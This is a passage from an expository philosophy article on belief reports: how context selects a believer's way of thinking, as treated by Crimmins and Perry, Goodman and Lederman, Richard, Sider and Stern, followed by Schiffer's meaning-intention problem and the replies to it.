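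Names don't help with Kripke's Pierre, or with Peter and Paderewski, because the reporter has only one name to use. Hearers then go by what the speakers are discussing or trying to explain. If the question is why Pierre complains about his neighbourhood, the report concerns the notion behind his complaints. The name used and the behaviour being explained can point to different notions. Suppose a reader of Twain's novel explains Miles's failure to bow by saying that he did not believe that Edward Tudor was of royal blood. The behaviour points to Miles's notion of the boy in rags, but the name points to his notion of the prince. Crimmins and Perry judge the report false, so they give the name more weight than the behaviour, though they state no rule for such cases.

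A speaker who sees the danger of confusion can add a few words, such as "the boy in front of him". Goodman and Lederman (2020), in *Perspectivism*, discuss a brief version of this device: "Peter knows that Paderewski (the pianist) is musically talented." They argue that the words in brackets help the hearer without adding to the knowledge that the speaker ascribes. In their example, Superman's enemy Luthor has no idea that there are any reporters, yet a speaker could truly say, "Luthor knows that Superman (the reporter) flies."

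### The woman in the phone booth

So far the cues have come from the "that"-clause or from outside the sentence. In a case that Mark Richard published in 1983, the cue is the expression that picks out the believer. A man looks out of his window at a woman in a phone booth across the street. He is also talking to a woman on the telephone, and he doesn't realise that she is the woman he sees. A runaway steamroller is heading for the booth. He waves to warn the woman in the booth but says nothing into the phone. Consider three things he might say:

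I believe she is in danger.

I believe you are in danger.

The man watching you believes you are in danger.

He could truly say "I believe she is in danger" while looking out of the window. He would refuse to say "I believe you are in danger" into the phone, and it seems that this would be false if he did. The woman then notices a man waving frantically from a building, and says into the phone that the man watching her believes that she is in danger. She is right, and if he agrees by saying "The man watching you believes that you are in danger", he is right too. Since he is that man, it seems to follow that "I believe you are in danger" is also true. Richard argued that it is, even if our first reaction is that it is false.

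Crimmins and Perry reply that the change from "the man watching you" to "I" changes which notion the report is about. They propose a principle of self-ascription: if someone says "I believe that … T …", the report is about the notion connected with the speaker's own use of the expression T. The man has a visual notion of the woman, which he associates with being in danger, and a telephone notion, which he associates with being the person he is addressing. When he says "you", he is using a word connected with his telephone notion. The content of "I believe you are in danger" is therefore:

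∃b [ B(man, b, t) ∧ Content(b, t) = p ∧ Responsible(telephone notion, r, b) ]

Here p is the proposition that the woman is in danger. No belief of his meets these conditions, so the report is false. When he agrees with her about the man watching her, the two of them are explaining the waving, which comes from his visual notion:

∃b [ B(man, b, t) ∧ Content(b, t) = p ∧ Responsible(visual notion, r, b) ]

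This is true. The believer, the time and the proposition are the same in both formulas, and only the notion differs.

The principle is plausible because people who report their own beliefs normally use words that express them. But it covers only reports that begin with "I believe", and it depends on a prior connection between the speaker's words and one of his notions. If Peter says "I believe that Paderewski had talent", the name is connected with two of his notions, so we must ask which one he is using it with. Usually there is an answer, because Peter is thinking of Paderewski either as a pianist or as a politician. Someone else who uses the name to report Peter's belief need not be thinking of Paderewski in either way.

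### Thelma and Shorty

Goodman and Lederman adapt a case from Stephen Schiffer in which even the expression for the believer stays the same. Thelma, a German visitor to New York who speaks no English, has her purse stolen by a man called Shorty. She doesn't get a good look at him, but she sees him limp away. The police call Shorty in for a lineup, and he makes sure to arrive first. Thelma is looking for a man with a limp, but she doesn't know how to ask the police to have the suspects walk, so she can't identify anyone. That night a friend of Shorty's tells the story in a bar. The friend says that because the lady saw Shorty getting away, "she knew Shorty limped", so he got there early. She didn't see him walk in, "so she didn't know Shorty limped", and he went free.

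Everyone in the bar understands this, and nobody thinks that the friend has contradicted himself. He uses "she knew" to talk about how Thelma thinks of the man who ran off with her purse, and "she didn't know" to talk about how she thinks of a man standing in the lineup. His choice of words can't explain the change, because the clause about Shorty is the same both times. Goodman and Lederman attribute it to a change in which of Thelma's ways of thinking is salient, but they don't try to explain in detail how salience works. In this example, though, much of what guides the hearers comes from the reason the friend gives before each claim. Each reason concerns an occasion on which Thelma saw Shorty or failed to see him walk.

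They think such cases are more typical than the famous ones about Superman and Clark Kent. When people describe someone's confusion about a thing, they rarely have two names for it, let alone two that everybody associates with the believer's two ways of thinking. A follower of Frege also has to explain the story in the bar, by holding that "Shorty" stands for a different way of thinking each time it is used. So whichever theory of names is right, we need an account of how the setting selects a way of thinking.

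### Perspectives

Goodman and Lederman accept direct reference, so they hold that the proposition that Superman flies is the proposition that Clark flies. In their simplified model of the mind, a person has a "box" for each verb such as "know" or "believe". Each box contains the sentences of an inner language, "mentalese", to which the person has that attitude. Lois Lane's "know" box contains a sentence corresponding to "Superman flies" but none corresponding to "Clark flies". Her "believe" box contains a sentence corresponding to "Clark doesn't fly".

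A belief report, on this theory, concerns a relation between a person, a proposition and a perspective, where a perspective is a set of mentalese sentences. With a for the believer, p for the proposition and π for the perspective that the context supplies, the condition for truth is:

Believes(a, p, π) ⇔ ∃s [ s ∈ π ∧ s means p ∧ s is in a's "believe" box ]

Here s ∈ π means that the sentence s belongs to the perspective. The condition for "knows" is the same, except that it uses the "know" box. So someone can truly say, "Lois knows that Superman flies, but she doesn't know that Clark flies," if the perspective changes halfway through. English allows such changes within a sentence. For example, while Nour is getting up from a chair, someone can truly say, "Nour is sitting now and Nour is not sitting now," because the two uses of "now" refer to different moments.

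Perspectives resemble the conditions on notions in Crimmins and Perry's constraint formula, since any suitable sentence in the set will make the report true. Goodman and Lederman explain why a perspective can't be just one sentence. A single mentalese sentence can mean, of at most one person, that he or she runs. If the context supplied only one sentence, the claim that there is at most one person who Alice knows runs would be true however many runners Alice knew about.

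Perspectives can fit into the grammar of English in two ways. The verb "believes" may express different relations in different contexts, as Richard held, or it may always express the same three-place relation, with an unpronounced element in the sentence standing for the perspective. Goodman and Lederman remain neutral, and the choice matters little for the present question. On both views a function assigns perspectives to contexts, and one still has to ask which perspective it assigns to a given context.

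They are more optimistic than Crimmins and Perry about a logic of belief sentences. Suppose that everything in a person's "know" box is also in that person's "believe" box. If "Lois knows that Superman flies" is true relative to some perspective, then the perspective contains a sentence with the right meaning that is in her "know" box. That sentence is also in her "believe" box, so "Lois believes that Superman flies" is true relative to the same perspective. So knowing implies believing, provided that the perspective does not change. Many other principles have similar proofs. For instance, the proof that someone who believes two things also believes their conjunction requires the assumption that a perspective containing two sentences also contains their conjunction.

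The principle that nobody believes both a proposition and its negation is harder to keep, even if it is limited to careful thinkers. The sentence "That Superman flies and that Clark doesn't fly are both things that Lois believes" sounds true. It contains only one attitude verb, so the perspective can't change partway through, and one perspective must contain both of the mentalese sentences. Relative to that perspective, Lois believes that Superman flies and also believes that he does not. So a context must sometimes include both of a believer's conflicting ways of thinking for a report to be true.

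### Building a perspective from its parts

Goodman and Lederman propose a principle they call elementary generation, on which every perspective has a generating set of simple mentalese expressions and contains exactly the sentences that one can build from them. Speakers and hearers then need only have in mind certain ways in which the believer thinks of the thing she is confused about. These determine which sentences the perspective contains, so nobody has to choose among sets of inner sentences. When someone says that Lois doesn't know that Clark flies, the way of thinking that goes with "Clark" is plainly relevant and the one that goes with "Superman" plainly isn't. The generating set therefore includes Lois's mental name for Clark and leaves out her mental name for Superman.

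The proposal also answers David Braun's objection that ordinary speakers have no such sophisticated thoughts about mental representations. Shorty's friend has never heard of mentalese, but he obviously has in mind two ways Thelma thinks of Shorty. Anyone who still dislikes the inner sentences can treat a perspective as a set of ways of thinking and adjust the truth condition.

Goodman and Lederman say that their principle does not decide whether the generating set includes ways of thinking that nobody in the conversation has in mind. Suppose Pierre has also seen an unlabelled photograph of London and believes that the city in it is pretty. Two of his neighbours, who know nothing about the photograph, are discussing why he complains about where he lives. His way of thinking of London as his home is relevant, and his way of thinking of it as "Londres" is to be ignored. "Pierre believes that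 London is pretty" is true in this conversation if the generating set includes the expression he formed from the photograph, and false if it doesn't.

Goodman and Lederman are reluctant to include everything that nobody has singled out to be ignored, because people are confused about so many things that hardly any context would then supply a perspective free of confusion. They want to make sense of remarks like "setting aside identity confusion". Including everything would also give the wrong verdict about the photograph. But a rule that excluded whatever is not salient would exclude too much. Pierre needs a mental expression for being pretty if he is to have any sentence about London's being pretty, and the neighbours may never have thought about how he thinks of prettiness.

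Elementary generation has another cost, which its authors work out themselves. Take this natural remark:

Lois doesn't know that, if Superman flies, then Clark flies.

Both names are in the "that"-clause, so both of Lois's ways of thinking are relevant, and the generating set includes her mental names for Superman and for Clark. One can use these names to build the mentalese sentence for "if Superman flies, then Clark flies", which is not in her "know" box, but also the one for "if Superman flies, then Superman flies", which is. Given direct reference, these two sentences mean the same thing. The perspective therefore contains a sentence with the right meaning that Lois knows to be true, so she does know that if Superman flies, then Clark flies, and the natural remark that she doesn't is false. "Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark" is false for the same reason.

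Goodman and Lederman accept this. They reply that such sentences are rare outside philosophy, and that pairs of names like "Superman" and "Clark" produce odd judgements even in sentences that don't report beliefs, as in Saul's example. They also argue that their view attributes far less error to ordinary speakers than a view on which names of the same thing are always interchangeable in belief reports. All of this may be right, but "Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark" is how nearly everyone introduces the subject, and it is a lot to give up. The problem arises because, on their view, a perspective belongs to the whole report. Crimmins and Perry assigned a notion to each role in the proposition, so they could require Lois's "Superman" notion in one place and her "Clark" notion in the other.

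### Richard's rules of translation

Richard's own theory, from his 1990 book *Propositional Attitudes*, ties the choice of representation to individual words. On this theory, someone who reports a belief offers her own sentence as a translation of a sentence the believer accepts, and the standards for a good translation vary with the conversation. Sider (1995) states the theory clearly before criticising it in *Three Problems for Richard's Theory of Belief Ascription*.

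Richard pairs each word with what it stands for. The sentence "Twain is happy" yields:

⟨ ⟨"is happy", happiness⟩, ⟨"Twain", Twain⟩ ⟩

"Clemens is happy" yields a different structure from "Twain is happy", although Clemens was Twain's real name. A believer's representational system consists of the structures yielded by all the sentences he accepts. A correlation is a function that takes each pair in the reporter's sentence to a pair with the same referent, so it can take "London" to "Londres" but not to "Paris". The context may also impose restrictions, each specifying which of a particular person's expressions a particular word may stand for. The report is true if at least one correlation obeys every restriction on the believer and turns the reporter's sentence into one that the believer accepts.

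Suppose that two people are watching their friend Hank read an article that mentions only "Clemens". They know he thinks that Twain is a novelist, and they wonder whether he thinks that Clemens is. Their shared interest creates this restriction:

Hank: "Clemens" → {"Clemens"}

While the speakers care which name Hank would use, the report "Hank believes that Clemens is a novelist" is false if he does not accept "Clemens is a novelist". Later they start counting the American novelists he has heard of: Faulkner, Hemingway, Clemens. They no longer care which name he would use, so the same report is true even if he does not accept that sentence.

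On this theory, Lois really doesn't know that if Superman flies, then Clark flies, as long as the conversation restricts each name to its counterpart in her mind. The story of Thelma is a little harder for the theory to explain, because Shorty's friend uses one name for one man, and the restriction on that name has to change between his two claims.

### When the restrictions conflict

Sider imagines a teacher and his friend Charlie discussing students who are taking an exam in the next room. When they talk about Odile, they are interested in her answers. She has answered "yes" to "Is Twain dead?", so they say that she believes that Twain is dead. When they talk about Amanda, they are interested in a picture of Twain on the wall, which she has spent hours admiring. Its caption never uses the name "Twain" and doesn't mention his death, and she takes the man in the picture to be alive. So Charlie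 says that Amanda does not believe that Twain is dead. Their conversation imposes two restrictions:

Odile: "Twain" → {"Twain"}

Amanda: "Twain" → {"he", "the man in the picture", …}

Neither of them realises that Odile is Amanda. Richard's restrictions apply to people, not to their names, so both restrictions apply to her. A report of her beliefs is true only if some correlation satisfies both, and none can. Every such report is therefore false in this conversation, including "Amanda believes that the sky is blue".

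Richard (1995), in *Defective Contexts, Accommodation, and Normalization*, replies that such a context is defective. We repair it by dropping just enough restrictions to remove the conflict, and then check whether the report is true on every repair. The report of Amanda's belief about the sky is true on every repair. "Amanda believes that Twain is dead" is true if we keep the restriction about the exam and false if we keep the one about the picture, so it is neither true nor false. Richard grants that this procedure alone does not give the right answer in every related case his critics have raised.

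Sider had already considered and rejected treating the reports as indeterminate. He argues that indeterminacy makes sense when speakers haven't made up their minds, as when someone calls a table flat and nobody has settled how flat it needs to be, but that the teacher and Charlie know exactly what they mean by each report. Definite intentions can also fail to settle a matter, though, when they conflict. Richard mentions two people who each have a clear standard example of "cooked" in mind, but one person's example of "cooked" is closer to the other's example of "raw". Neither person is being vague, but they have not fixed a common standard. In Sider's case, the two speakers agree with each other, and the conflict comes from a fact about the student that neither knows.

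One of Sider's own two repairs is to attach the restrictions to the names "Odile" and "Amanda". Then it can be true that Odile believes that Twain is dead and that Amanda does not, although they are the same person. Sider objects that someone would then seem both to believe and not to believe that Twain is dead. If the same objection is raised about the phone booth, where the man believes that the woman is in danger under one description of himself and not under another, Crimmins and Perry can answer that he has the belief with one notion and lacks it with the other, which is no contradiction.

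Sider's preferred repair replaces restrictions with permissions, so that a context lists what a word may stand for. Where two permissions apply to one person, she may be reported under either. This makes "Odile believes that Twain is dead" true again, but it also makes "Amanda believes that Twain is not dead" true, even though Amanda may be an excellent logician. Sider grants that Richard could reply that we naturally judge the two reports together, using a single correlation, which is a function and so can't take "Twain" both to "Twain" and to "he".

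His second problem blocks that reply. Jane is losing her sight, and a doctor shows her a ball he calls A. She says it is large. Later he shows her the same ball but calls it B, and she says it is red. The doctor and his colleagues care only whether Jane can recognize large red things, so he should be able to say truly, "Jane believes that A is large and A is red." But Jane accepts "A is large and B is red." A correlation is a function, so it cannot take the doctor's "A" to both "A" and "B", as his report requires. Oddly, the theory does allow the reverse, since a function may take both "A" and "B" to "A". Richard also cannot say that the doctor is making two separate reports, because Jane may later remember only that A was large or B was red. She then believes neither half on its own, but the doctor should still be able to report what she remembers.

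The obvious solution is to let a word stand for several of the believer's expressions at once. But this conflicts with permissions, which solve the other problem, because together they make it true that Amanda believes that Twain is dead and Twain is not dead.

The third problem concerns inferences to "there is someone". On Richard's theory, if Twain is a famous author and Odile believes that he is dead, then there is a famous author whom Odile believes to be dead. The same inference should work with "does not believe", but it fails. Suppose that Odile rejects "Twain is dead" but accepts "Clemens is dead", and thinks every other famous author is dead. With a restriction on "Twain", she does not believe that Twain is dead. But Richard places no restrictions on variables, so her acceptance of "Clemens is dead" counts as believing him to be dead, and there is no famous author whom she doesn't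 believe to be dead.

Sider shows that, on standard assumptions about "there is", this asymmetry threatens any theory on which swapping two names of one thing can make a difference to a report within a single context. Goodman and Lederman avoid this problem because, on their view, the difference comes from the perspective, and names of the same thing are interchangeable within one context. For the same reason, they can't say that Lois fails to know that Superman is Clark. A theory can get the right answer about Lois by letting each word select its own representation, or keep the ordinary logic of "there is" by letting the context select for the whole report, but none of these authors achieves both results.

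### Ways of believing as a parameter

More recently, Stern, in *Doxastic Semantics and Ways of Believing*, has built the idea into possible-worlds semantics, where a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. He starts from an argument by Scott Soames. The ancients believed that "Hesperus" refers to Hesperus and that "Phosphorus" refers to Phosphorus. Both are names of Venus, so by direct reference they believed that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Hesperus. In every possible world where this is true, there is one thing that both names refer to. If propositions are sets of worlds, adding the claim that there is such a thing doesn't change the proposition, so it follows that the ancients believed this claim too, which is false.

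Soames concluded that propositions are not sets of worlds. Stern instead makes belief depend on a way of believing, which is a function of the context and of the sentence after "believes that". In a simplified notation:

"A believes that S" is true at world w in context c ⇔ S is true at every world that is possible for A at w, given the way of believing W(c, S)

The two sentences about "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" express the same proposition but may select different ways of believing it. If so, different worlds may be open to the ancients in each case, and Soames's argument fails at its first step. Like Goodman and Lederman, Stern takes no side on whether the sensitivity belongs to the verb or to a hidden element.

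This works for propositions that could have been false. But given direct reference, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in every possible world, so the ancients believed it whatever their way of believing. Stern attributes our reluctance to say so to what such a report suggests. His theory also has difficulty with the case of Thelma. The embedded sentence "Shorty limped" is the same in both of the friend's claims, so only a change of context can select a different way of believing. Stern identifies contexts with possible worlds or other circumstances that make sentences true. If a context is a whole world, it stays the same throughout the friend's story. For the theory to work, a context must be smaller than a world, so that it can change from one clause to the next.

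### The speaker who has no part of the story in mind

These accounts stop selecting a way of thinking at different points. For example, the speaker who knows everything about Pierre says, with no period of his life in mind, that he believes that London is pretty. Crimmins and Perry's self-ascription principle does not apply, since she is not Pierre. The name "London" suits both of his notions, and she isn't explaining anything he did. So Crimmins and Perry's cues give her hearers no reason to prefer either notion.

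For Goodman and Lederman, it matters whether the speaker and her hearers are attending to both of Pierre's ways of thinking or to neither. If both are relevant, the perspective includes both, and her report is true, as is the report that he believes that London is not pretty. If neither is salient, elementary generation is compatible with several perspectives, and her report is true on some of them and false on others.

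Richard's theory gives a definite answer if the speaker and her hearers have no shared intention about the word "London". No restriction then applies, so "London" may stand for "Londres" and the report is true. The difficulty comes when there are too many restrictions, or when it is unclear whether a passing interest in Pierre's neighbourhood was enough to create a restriction.

In Stern's semantics, a function always assigns some way of believing to a context and sentence, so formally one is never missing. But in his models the ways of believing are only numbers used as labels. Stern acknowledges that more needs to be said about what ways of believing are and how a context determines them.

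Asudeh and Giorgolo explain how a speaker can switch from her own perspective to the believer's. In the same case, Peter's perspective contains two Paderewskis. They conclude that "Peter believes that Paderewski had no musical talent" seems to have no determinate truth value, because nothing in the sentence settles which of the two the speaker means.

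## Whether speakers can mean a way of thinking they cannot identify

A sentence may not settle which of Peter's two ways of thinking of Paderewski a report is about, but the speaker often can, because what she means depends on her as well as on her words. The British philosopher H. P. Grice turned this idea into a theory of meaning. Stephen Schiffer developed the theory further and used it to argue that people who report beliefs do not mean anything about ways of thinking.

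### What it takes to mean something

On Grice's theory, to mean something is to act with a certain kind of intention. The speaker wants her hearer to have a belief, and wants him to get it partly by recognising that this is what she wants. She needn't use words. Someone who pretends to be asleep during a dull speech can mean that she is bored, provided she intends her friend to see why she is doing it. Schiffer (2017), in *Gricean Semantics and Vague Speaker-Meaning*, gives a definition that runs roughly as follows:

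S means p by x ⇔ for some hearer A and some feature φ, S produces x intending S and A to know mutually that x has φ and, on this basis, that S produced x intending A to believe p

Here S is the speaker, x is what she says or does, and p is a proposition. Two people know something mutually if it is out in the open between them. When the speaker uses a sentence, φ is usually the fact that the sentence has a certain meaning in their shared language.

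Reference is then explained in terms of meaning, since a speaker refers to a thing if she means a proposition about it. In one of Schiffer's examples, Gretel sings "Let the Good Times Roll" and thereby means that her husband, Hansel, is out of town. She refers to Hansel, although no part of the song stands for him. If she instead says "He's out of town", she also refers to him with the word "he".

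The theory limits what people can mean. Gretel cannot mean that Hansel is out of town if she knows her hearer has no chance of working this out. It seems she also cannot intend her hearer to recognise that she is talking about something she has no conception of.

### Schiffer's argument

In 1992 Schiffer turned these limits against what he called the hidden-indexical theory of belief reports. An indexical is a word like "here", whose reference depends on the context, and on this theory a belief report works as though it contained an indexical that nobody hears. The version he considered is a close relative of Crimmins and Perry's theory. It gives "Ralph believes that Fido is a dog" this content:

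∃m [ Φ(m) ∧ B(Ralph, ⟨Fido, doghood⟩, m) ]

The angle brackets enclose the proposition that Fido is a dog, and B means that Ralph believes it under the way of thinking m. Φ is a type of way of thinking, and the context has to supply it. Mărășoiu explains in *Does the Hidden Indexical Theory of Belief Reports Have a Logical Form* that the formula mentions a type because Ralph's own ways of thinking are private to him, whereas the speaker and hearer need something accessible to both of them.

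One can set out Schiffer's argument, known as the meaning-intention problem, in four steps.

1. If the theory is true, a person who reports Ralph's belief means a proposition about some type Φ.
2. To mean a proposition about Φ, she must intend her hearer to recognise that she is talking about Φ.
3. People who report beliefs do not ordinarily have any such intention.
4. So they do not mean what the theory requires them to mean, and the theory is false.

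The hidden-indexical theorist is committed to the first step, and the second comes from Grice, so most of the dispute is about the third. Rappaport (2017), in *Is There a Meaning-Intention Problem?*, distinguishes three worries behind that step. Each rests on a general principle about what must be true of a speaker for them to mean a proposition about a thing.

- Awareness: she must be consciously aware that the thing is part of what she means.
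- Cognitive resources: she must have a concept of the thing, whether or not she is conscious of using it.
- Specificity: her intentions must pick out that thing rather than others that would serve just as well.

Someone who reports Ralph's belief seems unaware of referring to a type of way of thinking, and she may never have heard of such types. Even if she has, her intentions probably don't single one out.

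Schiffer later made the same complaint about theories on which people who claim to know something tacitly refer to a standard of knowledge. Defenders of those theories say we sometimes mistake a claim about a high standard for a claim about a low one. Schiffer found it highly implausible that speakers could be so confused about what they had said. He compared it to a sane and alert person asserting that it is raining in London while thinking she is asserting that it is raining in Oxford.

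### Several types that fit equally well

Education might enable speakers to satisfy the principles of awareness and cognitive resources. A philosopher who has read Schiffer has the concept of a type of way of thinking and may be attending to it as she speaks. But her intentions may still fail to single out one type, so specificity is the hardest of the three principles for a defender of the theory to satisfy.

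Suppose Pierre's neighbours are discussing why he complains about where he lives, and one of them says, "Pierre doesn't believe that London is pretty." She could mean ways of thinking of London as one's home, ways of thinking that go with the English name "London", or ways of thinking that come from walking its streets. These types differ, since a tourist, for instance, can walk the streets without living there. But Pierre's way of thinking of the city around him belongs to all three, and the one he formed in France belongs to none. Each type would therefore serve the neighbour's purposes, and if asked to choose, she could only answer that any of them would do.

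If she can mean a type only by intending it rather than the others, then she meant none of them. It follows from the principle of specificity that she did not mean any proposition of the form the theory requires.

A defender could say that the speaker meant something broader, such as any way of thinking of London that matters to the conversation. Her report would then be unspecific rather than indeterminate. But nothing in her intentions favours the broad type over the narrower ones either, so the same difficulty arises.

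In the neighbour's case, the type we choose does not affect the truth of her remark, since Pierre has no belief that London is pretty under a way of thinking of any of these types. Someone who gives up the principle of specificity can therefore say that her remark is true although its exact content is indeterminate. The choice does matter for the speaker who knows Pierre's whole story but has no part of it in mind. Some of the types that fit her intentions include only his French way of thinking, and others include only the one he formed in London. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true if we choose a type that includes only the French one, and false if we choose a type that includes only the other.

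### Weight, simultaneity and summer

Rappaport argues that the principles behind the meaning-intention problem are false, because ordinary talk about other things violates them. Consider these sentences:

This book weighs five pounds.

The flash and the bang happened at the same time.

It's summer.

A book's weight depends on which large body it is resting on. Whether two events happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference, which is, roughly, a state of motion relative to which one measures times and distances. For most of history nobody knew either of these facts. People still said true things about weights and simultaneous events, and the truth of those statements depended on the Earth's gravity and on the Earth as a frame of reference. So the principle of cognitive resources is false. The sentence about summer is evidence against awareness. Most speakers know that the seasons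 differ between the hemispheres, but someone can say that it's summer without thinking about hemispheres.

Stephen Neale discussed similar examples in "Silent Reference" (2016) and concluded that they do not help the hidden-indexical theory. Weight and simultaneity depend on things outside us that we can learn about. Once people have learned about time zones, hemispheres and frames of reference, and the words for them, they can easily say which one their claim concerns. Learning about ways of thinking does not similarly enable people to say which one their belief report concerns. If the hidden-indexical theory is true, even the philosophers who work on it cannot spell out the propositions they express when they report beliefs.

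Rappaport is not persuaded. He says he knows far more about modes of presentation than about simultaneity, of which he knows little except that it is relative to a frame of reference. This is a fair answer if the question is which subject is harder to grasp. But Neale's observation that theorists cannot say which type they mean bears more on whether speakers mean a specific type than on whether they have the cognitive resources to mean one. Someone who learns about hemispheres finds that she was already in a particular one, whereas a neighbour of Pierre's who learns about types of ways of thinking may find no fact about which type she had been talking about.

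Thomas Hofweber identified another difference in 1999. In a community that has never left the Earth, everyone weighs things on the same planet, so their claims about weight can all concern the Earth without anyone intending this or misunderstanding anyone else because of it. Suppose instead that half of them lived on the Moon, where things weigh about a sixth as much, and that nobody knew that weight varies. A person on the Moon who heard by phone from Earth that a parcel weighs five pounds would form a false belief about how heavy it would be for her. Rappaport concludes that people who don't know such a parameter exists must share it if they are to learn from one another's testimony.

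People who report beliefs do not share a single way of thinking, or a single type. Conversations about Pierre's life in France require a different type from conversations about his life in London. Rappaport therefore concedes that his examples do not explain how a belief report comes to be about a particular type. They show that speakers sometimes mean things about what they have no concept of, but in these examples the speakers' surroundings determine what they mean, because their intentions cannot. To defend the hidden-indexical theory, he says, one would have to argue that speakers do grasp ways of thinking and that their intentions pick out the right types, which brings back the problems that Schiffer and Neale raised.

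### Whether speakers have ways of thinking in mind

Lovas (1998), in *The Significance of Schiffer's Meaning-Intention Problem*, considers Schiffer's scepticism about whether we can know about modes of presentation unwarranted, and answers it with an account of the role they play in ordinary psychological talk. He does not defend the hidden-indexical theory, and he allows that its supporters may say too little about how we refer to modes of presentation.

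The story of Shorty, which Goodman and Lederman used to answer David Braun, supports the same conclusion. Shorty's friend has two of Thelma's ways of thinking in mind without needing any theory of them. Goodman and Lederman add that philosophers who, like Braun, think names of one thing are always interchangeable in belief reports have the harder task of explaining how people so regularly convey that someone is confused, when on this view many of the reports they use to do so are false.

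How we ask the speaker also matters. Unnsteinsson (2017), in *Saying without Knowing What or How*, observes that someone who says "It's raining" can readily answer "Where?", whereas someone who has reported a belief usually wouldn't understand if asked which mode of presentation she meant. He allows that there may be more intuitive ways of asking. Shorty's friend could certainly answer if a listener interrupted with "Do you mean the man she saw running away, or the man in the lineup?"

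Unnsteinsson mainly argues against the assumption that people know what they mean without having to interpret themselves. On Grice's theory, what a speaker means depends on her intention, and her belief about that intention is separate and may be wrong. Unnsteinsson cites a case, reported by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, of a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Experimenters flashed the word "Walk!" to his right hemisphere, and he got up to leave. Asked where he was going, he said he was off to get a Coke from the house. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the instruction, so he had made up an intention, but he reported it with complete confidence.

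Unnsteinsson also imagines a hypnotist instructing a woman, Beatrix, to tell her friend Abigail that she is going to the bank to deposit her daughter's savings. Once awake, Beatrix meets Abigail near a river while holding a fishing rod and a money box. She says that she is going to the bank and takes herself to mean the river bank. Unnsteinsson thinks she may have meant the financial institution and misunderstood herself.

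If he is right, a speaker can mean something without being aware of it. But an intention she is unaware of can be just as unspecific as one she is aware of. In Beatrix's case, the hypnotist's instruction determines which bank her hidden intention concerns, but nothing comparable determines which type of way of thinking Pierre's neighbour is talking about.

Rappaport has two arguments against specificity itself. One is that if people can mean propositions about frames of reference without having the concept, their intentions cannot determine which frame they mean. This is correct, but it helps only where something else determines the frame, as the Earth does for us. His other argument concerns descriptions that fit more than one thing. Someone says, "The book is covered with paint," meaning her hearer's favourite book, which is lying on the dining room table. Her words fit many books, but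 nothing makes any one fuller description, such as "the book on the table" or "your copy of *War and Peace*", the one she intended. It seems that she can think about the book without using any of them. Rappaport infers that the puzzle is primarily about thoughts and only secondarily about what people say.

Anyone who accepts Grice's theory will find that inference hard to resist, since the theory explains what a speaker means in terms of what she thinks and intends. Schiffer once asked what we gain by explaining meaning in terms of the content of beliefs if we then have nothing to say about that content. *Gricean Theories of Reference* (2025) answers that this strategy explains something even though it takes for granted beliefs that already refer to things. Still, if a speaker's intention does not select a type of way of thinking, explaining the meaning of her report in terms of that intention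 will not supply one.

The example of the book helps the hidden-indexical theorist less than it seems to. All the fuller descriptions pick out the one book on the table, which either is or isn't covered with paint. Shorty's friend is in a similar position, because any reasonable way of specifying how Thelma thinks of the man who ran off picks out the same way of thinking. But when a speaker has no part of Pierre's story in mind, the ways of completing her claim pick out different ways of thinking.

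### Referring with silent words

Neale has a further objection to theories on which the hidden indexical is an unpronounced expression in the sentence. Following Schiffer, he defines referring to something with an expression as intending one's hearer to recognise a fact about the expression and, partly on this basis, what one is referring to. When Gretel refers to Hansel with "he", she relies on her hearer to recognise the word "he". But most people do not know that there are any silent expressions, so they can hardly intend anyone to recognise facts about them. Neale concludes that, on such a theory, speakers are ignorant both of what they are referring to and of the expression they are using to do it.

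This does not apply to Crimmins and Perry's view as they present it, because they hold that no expression stands for the notion. It also does not apply to those who hold that the verb "believes" is context dependent, since speakers know that verb perfectly well.

The objection may be too strong against the theories to which it does apply. The Spanish sentence "Quiere comer" can mean that he wants to eat, though it has no audible subject. On a standard view in linguistics, its subject is a silent pronoun, and the speaker's intentions determine whom the pronoun stands for, though few Spanish speakers have heard of it. Rappaport argues that if Neale's objection is sound, philosophers can refute an established view in syntax on purely philosophical grounds, a kind of reasoning that Neale himself often criticises.

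Rappaport also thinks the definition of referring with an expression is defective. Suppose a school has a teacher and a pupil both called Bob, and a colleague tells the pupil's parents, "Bob will be teaching the class today." She relies on the word "teaching" to show which Bob she means. The definition therefore implies that she refers to the teacher with the word "teaching", which she clearly does not.

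Neale considers the reply that speakers have tacit intentions about silent expressions. Two of the four responses to his paper in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2017) raise doubts about this reply. Harris (2017), in *Speaker Reference and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that our representations of unpronounced expressions occur only in a self-contained component of the mind, so we cannot form intentions about them. Rappaport likewise thinks that Spanish speakers' knowledge of the silent pronoun is cut off from their general reasoning. If intentions to refer are also cut off in this way, he says, the theory loses much of the appeal of Grice's approach, which connected what speakers mean with their ability to reason from everything they know.

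Unnsteinsson defends the view that speakers can mean a way of thinking they cannot identify. Someone in Dublin who says "It's raining" has chosen to leave out "here", and leaving a word out can be as intentional as saying it. He thinks this omission could be the part of her utterance that corresponds to a silent expression. He adds that some linguists already credit speakers with intentions they would not recognise. On one theory, a person who says "cats", "children" or "geese" intends each time to produce a plural element that has no constant sound.

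The Spanish sentence is the most convincing of these replies, but it answers only half of Neale's objection. A Spanish speaker may know nothing of the silent pronoun, but she can still say who wants to eat if someone asks her. The example therefore doesn't show that speakers can refer to something they cannot identify.

Schiffer raised a related objection about grammar, which led to a long exchange with Peter Ludlow. The verb "believes" seems to relate two things, a person and a proposition, whereas the hidden-indexical formula relates three. Mărășoiu complains that the exchange conflated several issues, and he raises a dilemma about the phrase "under the mode of presentation m". If the verb requires such a phrase, it is odd that belief reports are complete English sentences without it. If the phrase is optional, it is odd that one cannot properly assess the truth of a report without it.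 Ludlow, with Richard Larson, offered a solution within semantics. Mărășoiu prefers one by Katarzyna Jaszczolt, on which ways of thinking come in when people interpret the report in context. Schiffer came to favour a rival to the hidden-indexical theory. He explains this in *Propositional attitudes in direct-reference semantics* (2000), which revises a proposal by François Recanati.

None of these solutions removes the difficulty about specificity, because each still needs something to select the type. Mărășoiu also suggests that the report might mean only that Ralph believes the proposition under a way of thinking that belongs to some type or other. Then the speaker would not have to mean a particular type. But every way of thinking belongs to some type, so the report would be true if Ralph believed the proposition in any way at all. Mărășoiu intends to include only types that are salient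 in the context, but something must still determine which types are salient.

### When nearly everything a speaker means is vague

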